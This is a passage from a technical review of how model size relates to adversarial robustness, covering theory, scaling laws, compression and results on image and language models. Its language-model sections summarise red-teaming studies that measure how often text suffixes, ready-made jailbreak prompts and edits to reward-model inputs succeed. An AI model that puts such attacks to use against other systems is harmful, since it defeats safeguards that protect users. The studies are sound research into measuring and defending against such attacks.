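Li and colleagues also give a lower bound of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2), which grows with k only if 2ε√(d/k) is below 1. For d = 784 and k = 10, ε must be below 0.056. The measured class distance on MNIST corresponds to an ε of 0.37, so the bound gives no useful minimum size there. The theorem's statement also omits a necessary condition on the extent of the surface. A surface less than 2ε across has room for only one class, so a classifier that always gives the same answer is robust.

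This lower bound does not assume that a small accurate classifier exists. Ordinary classification alone could require the large size, so the theorem doesn't show that, for low-dimensional data, robustness requires a larger classifier than ordinary classification does.

### Smoothness and the gap between training and new inputs

Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between their law of robustness and robust generalisation as an open problem. *Does Order Matter*, first released in February 2026, makes this connection for the Lipschitz constant. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared training error of at most σ² − ε, where σ² is the noise level. A change of size ρ moves each output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most

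σ² − ε + 2Lρσ + L²ρ².

On new inputs, no function has an expected error below σ², with or without an adversary. The error under attack is therefore at least ε − 2Lρσ − L²ρ² higher on new inputs than in training. For coin-toss labels, an exact fit, L = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.56. A smooth function that fits noise therefore cannot be robust on new inputs, though it can look robust in training.

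The rest of the proof shows that such a gap is possible only if the class of functions is rich enough to fit random signs. Measuring errors under attack at most doubles this richness compared with ordinary squared error. The resulting lower bound on the Lipschitz constant L is of order n^(1/d) for n examples, the same as Wu and colleagues found without an adversary. But the proof considers all functions with a given L, whatever their size, so it gives no lower bound on the number of parameters.

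The first version of the paper also has an experiment on MNIST. It trained convolutional networks with about 25,000 to 2.4 million parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 images, in 100 combinations, and recorded the steepest slope between any two training images. The best fit was

L ∝ n^0.16 · p^0.03,

with p the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke's formula has exponents of 0.5 and −0.5, and Wu and colleagues' has n^0.1 if the effective dimension is 10. The paper concludes that the weaker law describes MNIST better, though the fit explains only 31% of the variation.

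This is weak evidence against the stronger law, which only sets a minimum for L. In most of the combinations, p was larger than n times the effective dimension, and the law allows smooth functions in that range. The slope measurement may also hide the effect of p. The experiment squeezed all outputs into the range from −1 to 1, so if a network separates the classes confidently, its steepest slope is roughly 2 divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. That distance doesn't depend on the network.

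### Learners and attackers with limited computation

A small robust classifier may exist even if no efficient learner can find it. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) constructs tasks that an efficient learner can solve only with a much larger model than the task requires. The paper counts parameters in bits, so its results are about description size.

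The basic task has a secret string P of α bits. An input is another string, and its label is the parity of the number of positions where both strings have a 1. If P is truly random, a model much shorter than P predicts the labels of new inputs about as well as a coin toss. Garg and colleagues instead generate P from a seed of λ bits with a pseudorandom generator. A learner with unlimited time can find the seed and store only that. An efficient learner can work out P from examples by solving linear equations, but it cannot find the seed. If it could succeed with a model much shorter than P, it could be used to distinguish P from a truly random string, which no efficient algorithm can do.

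The construction adds a second pseudorandom string, Q, with β bits, so that a robust classifier must be larger. Each input contains a message m twice, once in plain form and once in an error-correcting code with bits of Q added as a mask. The label depends on m and P. Without an adversary, the classifier reads the plain copy and needs only P. The adversary replaces the plain copy with random bits and adds some errors to the masked one. A classifier that stores Q can remove the mask, correct the errors and recover m, but if it stores too little of Q, the masked copy looks random. Each input uses only a few positions of P and Q and specifies which ones, so inputs can stay short.

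The lengths α and β can be any polynomials in λ with α below β. For λ = 256, α = λ³ and β = λ⁴, the formulas give:

| Learner | Goal | Enough storage | Too little storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Accurate and robust | 2λ, or 512 bits | – |
| Efficient | Accurate | About α, or 2.1 megabytes | α/2, or 1.0 megabyte |
| Efficient | Accurate and robust | α + β, or 539 megabytes | cβ/log λ, or c times 67 megabytes |

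The constant c does not depend on λ, but the paper does not give its value. All these results assume that one-way functions exist.

Unlike the grid task, this task has a short and fast robust classifier, because a model that contains the seeds can expand them whenever it needs P and Q. Degwekar and colleagues had already used a cryptographic key to hide a short robust classifier, but no efficient learner could be robust in their task. In the new task, a learner with limited computation can still be robust by storing more.

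Limiting the attacker can instead reduce the size needed for robustness. In another task, every input contains its label together with a digital signature and the key for checking it. An efficient attacker cannot forge a signature for the wrong label. The classifier lists the possible signed labels in the altered input and picks the one with a valid signature, so it needs no stored bits and no training data. An attacker with unlimited time can forge the other signature and mix the two signed labels half and half. The classifier then needs another copy of the label, which is masked with a secret string of α bits. No learner whose models have α/2 bits or fewer can get its error rate under this attack below one third.

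Real attackers have limited computing power, so the larger model in this task protects only against attacks that nobody can carry out. The task also relies on signatures in the inputs, which photographs don't contain, and Garg and colleagues leave open whether similar effects occur in natural tasks.

### Whether natural images are easier

The main argument that natural images are easier is Yang and colleagues' finding that image classes are far apart compared with the usual perturbation budgets. A classifier that picks the class with the nearest member is therefore robust, and they prove that its scores can be smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r when classes are at least 2r apart. They also argue that closer pairs of images from different classes must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets.

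Li and colleagues reply that a smooth function may still require a large network. The classes in their grid task are also separated, so separation alone doesn't guarantee that a small network is enough. That task is hard because neighbouring points have unrelated labels, and natural images may be more orderly.

Yang and colleagues' random-label test gives mixed evidence on this. On MNIST, the smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.737 with the real labels and 0.231 with random ones. On CIFAR-10, the distances are 0.212 and 0.125. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest one with a different label barely changes with random labels, falling from 0.479 to 0.476. Closeness in the max norm therefore seems to be a poor guide to what a CIFAR-10 photograph shows, and a robust classifier has to rely on something more complicated.

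A more direct test is to train a network on the test images as well. Trained this way, the architecture that had reached 44% under attack reached 99.99% on CIFAR-10 and 99.90% on the photographed house numbers. It is therefore large enough to be robust on nearly all the images in the collection, so a lack of size cannot by itself explain the 44%. But the network may have memorised the test images, so the result does not show that a network of this size could be robust on new photographs.

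Better training can also narrow the gap without a larger network. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a method that penalises changes in the output under attack. On the house numbers, accuracy under attack rose from 54.4% to 62.4%, and the gap between training and test images shrank from 33 to 8 percentage points.

Prach and Lampert point to the amount of data instead. They found that networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 could fit their training images robustly, but did much worse on new ones. More training data reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found a counterpart to the fragile coordinate in natural images. Some directions in pixel space contain only a tiny share of the variation between images, yet classifiers given only those directions were still very accurate. Small changes can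 erase this information, so a robust classifier can't rely on it. This supports the idea that robust classification is a harder task on real photographs, but not that it requires an exponentially large model.

More data can require a larger model. Prach and Lampert consider data in a d-dimensional unit cube for which some classifier is robust to max-norm changes of δ. They prove that 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples are then enough for 99% average accuracy against changes of up to δ/2. For ten dimensions and δ = 0.1, that is 370 billion examples. Their proof uses the nearest-neighbour rule, which stores all the training examples.

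## How robustness has changed with the size of trained networks (2017–2026)

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks of several sizes to withstand attacks. The smallest failed at a task they could learn without an adversary, which suggested a connection between size and robustness a year before the first theorems on the subject.

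Their method, adversarial training, puts one search inside another. The inner search looks for the change δ that most increases the network's loss on an image, and the outer search adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the changed images:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner search starts at a random point near the image. It repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel whose total change exceeds the budget. On MNIST, the budget was 0.3 per pixel, and the search took 40 steps of 0.01.

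### Doubling a small network

The smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters (small patterns of weights that slide across the image), followed by a layer of 64 units. Mądry and colleagues kept doubling all three numbers. Most of the weights lead into the layer of units, so each doubling roughly quadruples the parameter count, from about 13,000 to 200,000 after two doublings and 3.3 million after four.

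According to Bubeck and Sellke's reading of the paper's chart, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% near 3 million. The smallest networks gave every image the same label, which yields 10% accuracy with ten digits. Ordinary training could make these same networks accurate, so with the paper's method, robustness required a larger network than accuracy did.

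The jump shows how large a network had to be before adversarial training worked at all. Robust networks with fewer than 200,000 parameters may still exist. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, so rounding each pixel undoes a change of 0.3 except at the grey edges of the strokes. A small, accurate network that rounds its input first would probably be fairly robust.

The 95% also depends on the attack. A network with the layer sizes reached after four doublings classified 93.2% of test images correctly against the 40-step attack, but 89.3% against a 100-step attack started from 20 random points. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) concluded that even MNIST was far from solved, because every network could still be fooled by changes too small to make sense to a person.

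On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider. With ordinary training, it reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under attack with a budget of 8/255. They expected still larger networks to do better.

### What the law of robustness predicted

Under the law of robustness, a smooth fit to n noisy examples in d dimensions takes on the order of nd parameters. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke estimated this at 10⁶ to 10⁷, compared with the 2·10⁵ to 3·10⁶ at which the trained networks became robust. They call the comparison highly speculative. It assumes that:

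- the digits vary in 15 to 150 effective dimensions, not 784 (two published estimates are slightly above 10);
- the constants and logarithms in the law are close to 1;
- the few percent of digits that good networks get wrong can stand in for label noise;
- low error under attack on new images implies a low training error and a small Lipschitz constant;
- a law for Euclidean distance also holds in the max norm.

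The MNIST experiment does little to favour Bubeck and Sellke's law over the classical rule of one parameter per equation. They argue that their estimate is much closer to the observed range than the classical one, which they put at the order of 10⁴, but they count only one equation per image. The network has ten outputs, and counting each separately gives 600,000 equations, which is inside the observed range.

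In "A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" (2021), Bubeck and Sellke estimated how many parameters a robust ImageNet classifier needs. They multiplied the 14 million training images by the effective dimension of the data, which they guessed is a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image. This gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so they may have performed poorly simply because they were too small.

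Some leading networks are still at the lower end of that range. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, which have about 200 million parameters each, among the 24 highest-ranked robust ImageNet models of February 2025. Three others on the list each started from the trained weights of one of these two.

*VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 robust ImageNet networks. They label between 26% and 64% of images correctly when an attack can change each pixel by up to 4/255, and between 50% and 84% when the images are unaltered. The ordinary network used as a reference labels 93.58% of unaltered images correctly. In 2020, the best result Rice and colleagues reported with the same limit on pixel changes was 37%, though against a different attack.

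Robust accuracy is therefore still far below ordinary accuracy, which is consistent with the prediction. But ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L have only one-fiftieth of the ten billion parameters at the low end of the prediction, so their results don't show whether a network of that size would close the gap. Rankings also reflect differences in training, not just size. In the 2026 comparison that includes these two networks, a smaller and older design was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker data augmentation.

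The predicted number is also very sensitive to its inputs. Nearly all of these networks train only on the standard ImageNet training set, which has 1.28 million images, not 14 million. Bubeck and Sellke cite one estimate that the effective dimension of ImageNet is about 40.

| Training images | Effective dimension | Parameters, as nd |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 700 to 7,000 | 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ |
| 14 million | 40 | 6·10⁸ |
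| 1.28 million | 700 to 7,000 | 9·10⁸ to 9·10⁹ |
| 1.28 million | 40 | 5·10⁷ |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L already have four times as many parameters as the last figure requires. If that figure is right, a shortage of parameters can't explain why they fail under attack. Bubeck and Sellke warn that data confined to a small region behave as though they had more dimensions, which would raise the requirement again. The estimates span more than three orders of magnitude, so the law doesn't give a usable target size for ImageNet.

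### Scaling laws for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied size and data systematically in 238 adversarial training runs. To fit their scaling laws, they used networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million artificial images, made by generators that imitate CIFAR-10. The budget was 8/255, as in 2017. One of their formulas for the loss on test images is

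loss = A/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The constants B and E depend on how closely the artificial images resemble real ones. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and E remains. The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, but accuracy under attack tracks it closely, falling by about 0.75 percentage points for each increase of 0.01.

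Because the exponents are small, returns diminish quickly. By this formula, going from 6 million to 60 million parameters raises accuracy under attack by about 5 points, and going from 300 million to 3 billion raises it by only 2.

The best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, of which 300 million were distinct. Against a standard set of four attacks, it classified 73.71% of test images correctly, a record in 2024. Based on the fitted constants, an infinitely large network trained on the same images would gain about 4 points. Unlimited images of the same quality would add about 6 more, and making the images match CIFAR-10 perfectly would add another 6. Size therefore accounts for only a quarter of the gap between the record and the predicted limit of about 90%.

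An earlier record-holding network, with 267 million parameters and 70.69% accuracy under attack, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image.

The best balance between network size and the number of images depends on the quality of the images. As available computation increases, the two should grow at roughly the same rate if the images are good. With the worst images, most of the extra computation should go into a larger network, because more bad images add little.

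The 2024 record holder is also a compact classifier by the usual comparison. Its parameters take up 1.5 gigabytes at 32 bits each, while its 300 million distinct training images take up about 920 gigabytes, roughly 600 times as much. However, the artificial images contain much less information than their file size suggests, because the generators that made them were trained on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. Those photographs take up only 154 megabytes, about a tenth of the size of the network.

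### The cost of training and the limit near 90%

A step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on a batch of images. An ordinary step takes the equivalent of about 3 passes. Their adversarial step takes 27, of which 21 are for a ten-step search for harmful changes to the images and 6 are for updating the weights.

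Developers can use more computation in training to reduce the computation needed to run the network. Under the scaling law, a network half the optimal size needs about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss, because it needs more images. Each prediction then takes about half as much computation.

Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. The record run took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any measurement, but even a large error in it would leave the computation impractical.

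To find out why accuracy levels off, three members of Bartoldson's team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the record network. If people label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the limit of the scaling law. Based on the three members' answers and those of GPT-4, a commercial AI model, the team judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some of these appeared to show a different animal. Without the 727 images, the network's accuracy under attack is 79.49%.

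Three raters from the same team are a small sample, and the attacks targeted a network, not the raters. Still, the result qualifies the finding of Yang and colleagues that the nearest CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes are separated by several times the attack budget. Distances between existing photographs don't show how much a picture of a horse must change before a person sees a dog. For about 7% of the test images, a change within the budget seems to be enough to alter the class a person sees, so no classifier of any size should be expected to keep the original label on these images.

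### Networks built to be smooth

Accuracy under attack is an upper estimate of robust accuracy, since a better attack may succeed where others failed. For a smooth network, the gap between the two highest scores can guarantee that no attack up to a certain size changes the label. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test images whose label is both correct and guaranteed in this way. Prach and Lampert trained networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the whole network does too.

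Checking an image takes a single run of a smooth network. A competing method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and combines the network's answers. This usually takes several thousand runs per image, so even a small network needs a lot of computation to use. Smooth networks instead need a lot of computation to train, and Prach and Lampert usually made 3,000 passes through the data.

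These guarantees cover much smaller changes than the attacks above make. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or 0.14. Changing all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255 gives a distance of 1.74, twelve times as much. Certified accuracies therefore can't be compared directly with the record network's 73.71%.

Network size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle here either. Prach and Lampert cite a large comparison of smooth networks in which designs that needed very different amounts of memory and computation reached similar robust accuracy. Their own experiments suggested that the main obstacle was a shortage of data. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scaling law, in which the amount and quality of the images account for more of the remaining gap than network size does.

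### Larger networks without adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also found that larger networks trained in the ordinary way were more robust to single-step attacks, especially when the budget was small. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) added filters to a seven-layer network and found that the extra capacity gave no real robustness against an attack that optimises the change to the input more thoroughly. In the earlier tests, extra capacity had apparently made the networks harder for a simple search to fool, without removing the changes that fool them.

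A more recent result looks much more favourable to size. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The average attack success rate was 13.4 points lower with ten times as many parameters and 3.2 points lower with ten times as many training images.

But the "attacks" in this average are random perturbations, two kinds of geometric mask, manipulated objects, image corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. None of them searches for the change that a particular network handles worst. The average is therefore closer to noise-robust loss than to adversarial loss, and the two can differ greatly in high dimensions. It is good evidence that larger networks perform better on unusual images, but we can infer little from it about how they perform against a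 determined adversary.

Even for these milder changes, size is only part of the explanation. Larger models tended to have more training data (correlation 0.59), so a simple fit to either picks up some of the other's effect. One family trained on a carefully selected dataset did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images.

### Language models

Attacks on language models usually add or replace text, so no pixel budget applies. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues limited most of their attacks to ten extra tokens (words or pieces of words) at the end of the input. They tested two model families, one ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and the other from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as recognising spam, where it is clear whether an attack has succeeded.

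Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the success rate of one attack fell from almost 100% for the smallest model in the first family to below 20% for the largest. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

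In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) found a similarly irregular pattern in reward models, which score chatbot responses. They tested three sizes of model from one developer, none of which, as far as they knew, had been adversarially trained. An attack succeeded if small edits made a rejected response score higher than the preferred one.

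| Parameters | Success of simple character and word edits | Success of inserting an unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 86.0% | 0.46% |
| 3 billion | 57.3% | 0.56% |
| 8 billion | 84.0% | 2.01% |

The inserted sentence counts as successful if it raised the score of a good response. The mid-sized model was the most robust to edits, and the largest was the worst at ignoring irrelevant text. With only three models, the mid-sized model's lead could be an accident of training, but the results show no steady benefit from size.

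Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. On several of the tasks that Howe and colleagues studied, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation in total, because each example takes more computation to process. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead but did not widen it.

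Larger models generalised better when the attack changed slightly. After training against text at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the text was inserted a little earlier, while smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. Robustness did not transfer reliably to text at the beginning for any model size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Dai and colleagues, by contrast, larger networks generally did worse against unfamiliar attacks.

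Tamber and colleagues combined four kinds of adversarial training in a reward model with 3 billion parameters. The success rate fell from 93.3% to 62.7% for attacks that made simple edits, and from 2.33% to 0.03% for attacks that inserted sentences. For attacks that used replacements that fit the context, it fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, although they needed more edits. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed, from 63.3% to 62.9%. The training took about 9 hours on four high-end processors.

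### The attacker's computation

These success rates also depend on how extensively the attacker searches. After Tamber and colleagues trained a text-retrieval model against simple edits, a moderate search succeeded 9% of the time, while a search with four times as many steps and more candidates at each step succeeded 78% of the time. A comparison between small and large models can be similarly misleading if the search is too weak to find most of the failures.

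Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needs to maintain a 2% success rate as the defender uses more compute for adversarial training. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could maintain that rate with less than double its own. This relationship shifted in the defender's favour as models got larger. No model in the study had reached the point where attacking it took more compute than defending it, but a sufficiently large model could if the trend continues.

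In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured how much computation it takes to get chatbots to produce harmful text. They compared versions of one model with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The computation needed for a 50% success rate was 20 times higher on the larger version for a computationally intensive search, but only 2.8 times higher for ready-made prompts, which need little computation. After ten steps, the search succeeded 73% of the time against the larger version, compared with 99% against the smaller one. The ready-made prompts still succeeded 94% of the time against the larger version.

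Much of the 20-fold increase arises because the larger model takes about 14 times as much compute to run, and each step of the compute-heavy search runs the target model many times. The developer also needs about 14 times as much compute for every ordinary request.

Training also changed how much computation an attack needed when model size stayed the same. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the more compute-intensive search needed more than eight times as much computation after the final stage of training as against the original model. After an earlier stage, the search never reached a 50% success rate within ten steps, so the later training had made the model easier to attack.

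## Whether robust networks can be compressed (2018–2026)

Adversarial training often fails on small networks, but small robust networks may still exist. A more direct way to test this is to train a large robust network, shrink it, and measure how much robustness remains. If the shrunken network still withstands attacks, its size in bits is an upper limit on the size needed for that level of robustness. A failed attempt shows much less, because a better method might have succeeded.

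### What compression removes

Pruning deletes weights by setting them to zero. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example as one of 256 values (8 bits) instead of a 32-bit number. Distillation replaces a large teacher network with a small student trained to copy it, so only the student's weights count toward the description size.

One version of VGG-16, an image network, has 15.3 million weights, which take up 61.2 megabytes at 32 bits each. Deleting 90% of them leaves 6.1 megabytes of weights, but the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. A list with one bit per original weight adds 1.9 megabytes. Since 90% of its entries are zeros, a good code can shorten it to 0.47 bits per original weight, or 0.9 megabytes. The pruned model then takes up 7.0 megabytes, so storing the list reduces the compression ratio from 10 to 8.7.

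The record of which weights remain takes up a larger share of the model when those weights are few and stored in few bits. If 1% of the weights remain at 8 bits each, the record takes up as much space as the weights themselves. The model is then about 200 times smaller than the original, rather than the 400 times expected from multiplying the two savings (100 from removing weights and 4 from storing the rest in fewer bits). Deleting whole filters needs no such record because it leaves an ordinary, narrower network.

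### Pruning a large network or training a small one

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, compared two ways of making a small network. They adversarially trained networks of several widths, and also pruned filters from wide networks during adversarial training until they matched the narrow ones in size. Their smallest MNIST network, with about 13,000 parameters, is the one on which Mądry and colleagues' training had failed.

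| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest, trained directly | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| MNIST, smallest, pruned from one 8 times as wide | 97.3% | 92.2% |
| MNIST, 8 times as wide | 98.9% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10, quarter width, trained directly | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10, quarter width, pruned from full width | 78.9% | 47.2% |
| CIFAR-10, full width (ResNet-18) | 82.7% | 49.3% |

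The jump in robustness that Mądry and colleagues saw at around 200,000 parameters was therefore due to a limit of their training, since a network with about one-fifteenth as many parameters can be robust to the same kind of attack. On CIFAR-10, where training the smaller network directly also worked, pruning gained only about 2 points. These tests used gradient searches like those used in training, so stronger attacks would probably lower all the figures somewhat.

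Pruning usually deletes the weights closest to zero. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, instead gave each weight an importance score. They adjusted the scores by gradient descent so that the network made up of the highest-scoring weights had a low loss under attack. They then deleted the other weights and trained the remaining ones further. The table shows their results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. The sizes include the record of which weights remain.

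| Weights kept | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Under attack, equally sparse network trained from scratch | Size at 32 bits | Size at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82.7% | 51.9% | – | 61.2 MB | 15.3 MB |
| 10% | 80.5% | 49.5% | 45.6% | 7.0 MB | 2.4 MB |
| 5% | 78.9% | 48.7% | 42.3% | 3.6 MB | 1.3 MB |
| 1% | 73.2% | 41.7% | 24.6% | 0.8 MB | 0.3 MB |

The accuracies are for unquantised networks, but storing the pruned networks' weights in 8 bits lowered their accuracy by less than half a point. Sehwag and colleagues also tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. The full network was 48.3% accurate against AutoAttack, and the network with 5% of the weights was 44.8% accurate. Pruning lowered accuracy by about as much as it did against the gradient search.

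At 8 bits per weight, the network with 5% of its weights takes up less than a hundredth of the space of the CIFAR-10 training photographs, which total 154 megabytes, and training also used 500,000 additional images. This level of robustness therefore doesn't require storing the training set.

### Pruning results from 2025

Small changes in the importance scores can change which weights the method keeps. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, made the choice more stable by shifting the scores in the most harmful direction during the search and then adjusting them to do well despite the shift. These are their best results at each level of pruning, with standard accuracy first and accuracy under AutoAttack second:

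| Network | All weights | 10% kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 81.6 / 49.4 | 82.1 / 50.3 | 82.7 / 49.5 | 81.5 / 43.0 |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 83.7 / 50.1 | 82.3 / 51.8 | 82.5 / 51.0 | 76.3 / 44.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.3 / 36.8 | 55.0 / 25.6 | 43.9 / 22.1 | 34.2 / 15.8 |

On CIFAR-10, deleting 95% of the weights did not reduce robustness. The small gains in robustness are hard to interpret because the pruned networks got 100 extra passes of training with a method that was not used on the full networks. But this extra training isn't what preserved the robustness. ResNet-18 was already 49.6% accurate under attack before it began, with 90% of the weights deleted and the others unchanged.

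Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Sehwag and colleagues took an ordinary VGG-16 with 0% accuracy under attack and deleted half its weights without changing the others. The resulting network was 43.5% accurate under attack, most of what adversarial training achieves. Recording which weights were deleted takes at most one bit per original weight, or 1.9 megabytes in total.

Pruning reduces robustness much more on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 lost nearly a third of its accuracy under attack when 10% of its weights remained. It may have fewer weights to spare, since it has only 25.5 million for 1,000 classes. Sehwag and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, where a very wide network lost only 0.3 points after 90% of its weights were deleted, less than a narrower one lost. Some of the ImageNet loss may be avoidable, because that network had only 25 passes of further training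 after pruning, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10.

Robustness is harder to preserve when pruning removes whole filters instead of single weights. When filter pruning cut the number of operations 15-fold, ResNet-18 still reached 48.6% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, but VGG-16's accuracy fell from 45.1% to 37.2%.

Many older claims about robust pruning rest on weaker tests. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 26 methods in *Adversarial Pruning* and found that the original papers had tested only nine of them with AutoAttack, though some of the papers predate it. Three papers had used gradient searches of fewer than ten steps, which can easily miss harmful changes.

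### Whether sparsity itself adds robustness

Some researchers make the stronger claim that having few non-zero weights makes a network more robust, as Yiwen Guo and co-authors argued in 2018. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review, describes a proof that weight sparsity and robustness are correlated, and experiments in which sparsity helped adversarially trained networks.

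Pruning has a poor record as a defence on its own. According to Sehwag and colleagues, some of these methods fail at high levels of pruning. Another, which switches off units at random while the network runs, lost robustness once attackers took the defence into account. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) reports that networks with 80% of their weights deleted withstood attacks better than full networks at nearly every attack strength on two image collections. But the pruned networks were also trained differently, with a method meant to help them handle unfamiliar kinds of image, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pruning.

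Sparsity can also make a network less robust. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, studied networks in which a few neurons or a few directions carry most of the weight, which makes the rest easy to delete. Suppose a layer stretches its input by a factor of 1 in each of 100 directions. If the same total weight (measured by the sum of the squared factors) is concentrated in four directions, each factor is 5, and an adversary's change along one of them has five times the effect. Concentrating the weight therefore raises the layer's Lipschitz constant.

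Their experiments matched this prediction. Networks became less robust as training pushed them toward such structures, even when the training was adversarial. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 that they had made easy to prune kept more of its robustness under heavy pruning than an ordinary one did, but it was less robust at every level of pruning than the ordinary network was before pruning.

The strong claim that deleting weights can replace adversarial training has therefore failed under adaptive attacks. Moderate pruning may still improve robustness slightly. In the 2025 pruning results, moderate sparsity was accompanied by gains of about a point under AutoAttack, though the extra training could also explain them.

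### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Researchers have made similar claims about quantisation. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites a study in which 8-bit networks withstood some attacks better than full-precision ones, but points out that the attacks were designed for ordinary networks. Rounding can defeat an attack without making the network robust. If a network rounds the values passed between its layers as well as its weights, its output changes in steps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives a gradient-based attack no direction in which to search. *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks* (2019) found this effect and concluded that quantisation alone gives poor protection.

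*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested a ResNet-34 on ImageNet at several precisions. The versions with 2-bit and 4-bit weights were more accurate than the 32-bit version under very small changes to the image, but their accuracy fell faster as the changes grew. Quantisation also gave little protection against adversarial patches, which strongly alter one area of the image.

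Li, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, attributed conflicting results in part to whether studies used robust training and, if so, at which stage of quantisation. On the question of size, *HYDRA* offers the modest but useful finding that going from 32 to 8 bits hardly degraded a robust network.

### Copying a larger network

The law of robustness limits a student as it does any network of its size, but distillation works well within that limit on CIFAR-10. In *MMARD* (2025), a ResNet-18 student's accuracy came within 0.29 points of its larger teacher's on unaltered images and within 0.64 points under one strong attack. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, also report transferring robustness from large networks to compact ones. The method in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable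 Examples* (2026) gave students higher accuracy under AutoAttack than the methods it was compared with, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* classifies one network as a bad teacher even though it is 63.4% accurate under AutoAttack. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found that existing methods transferred little robustness from several highly ranked networks to small students. The students may be too small to compute what these teachers compute, or the training may be at fault, but we can't tell which from these failures alone.

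### How many bits a parameter stores

Morris and colleagues measured 3.6 bits per parameter across hundreds of language models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but other experiments give lower figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits by Allen-Zhu and Li, who used made-up facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed Morris and colleagues' approach with random labels and got about 0.8 bits.

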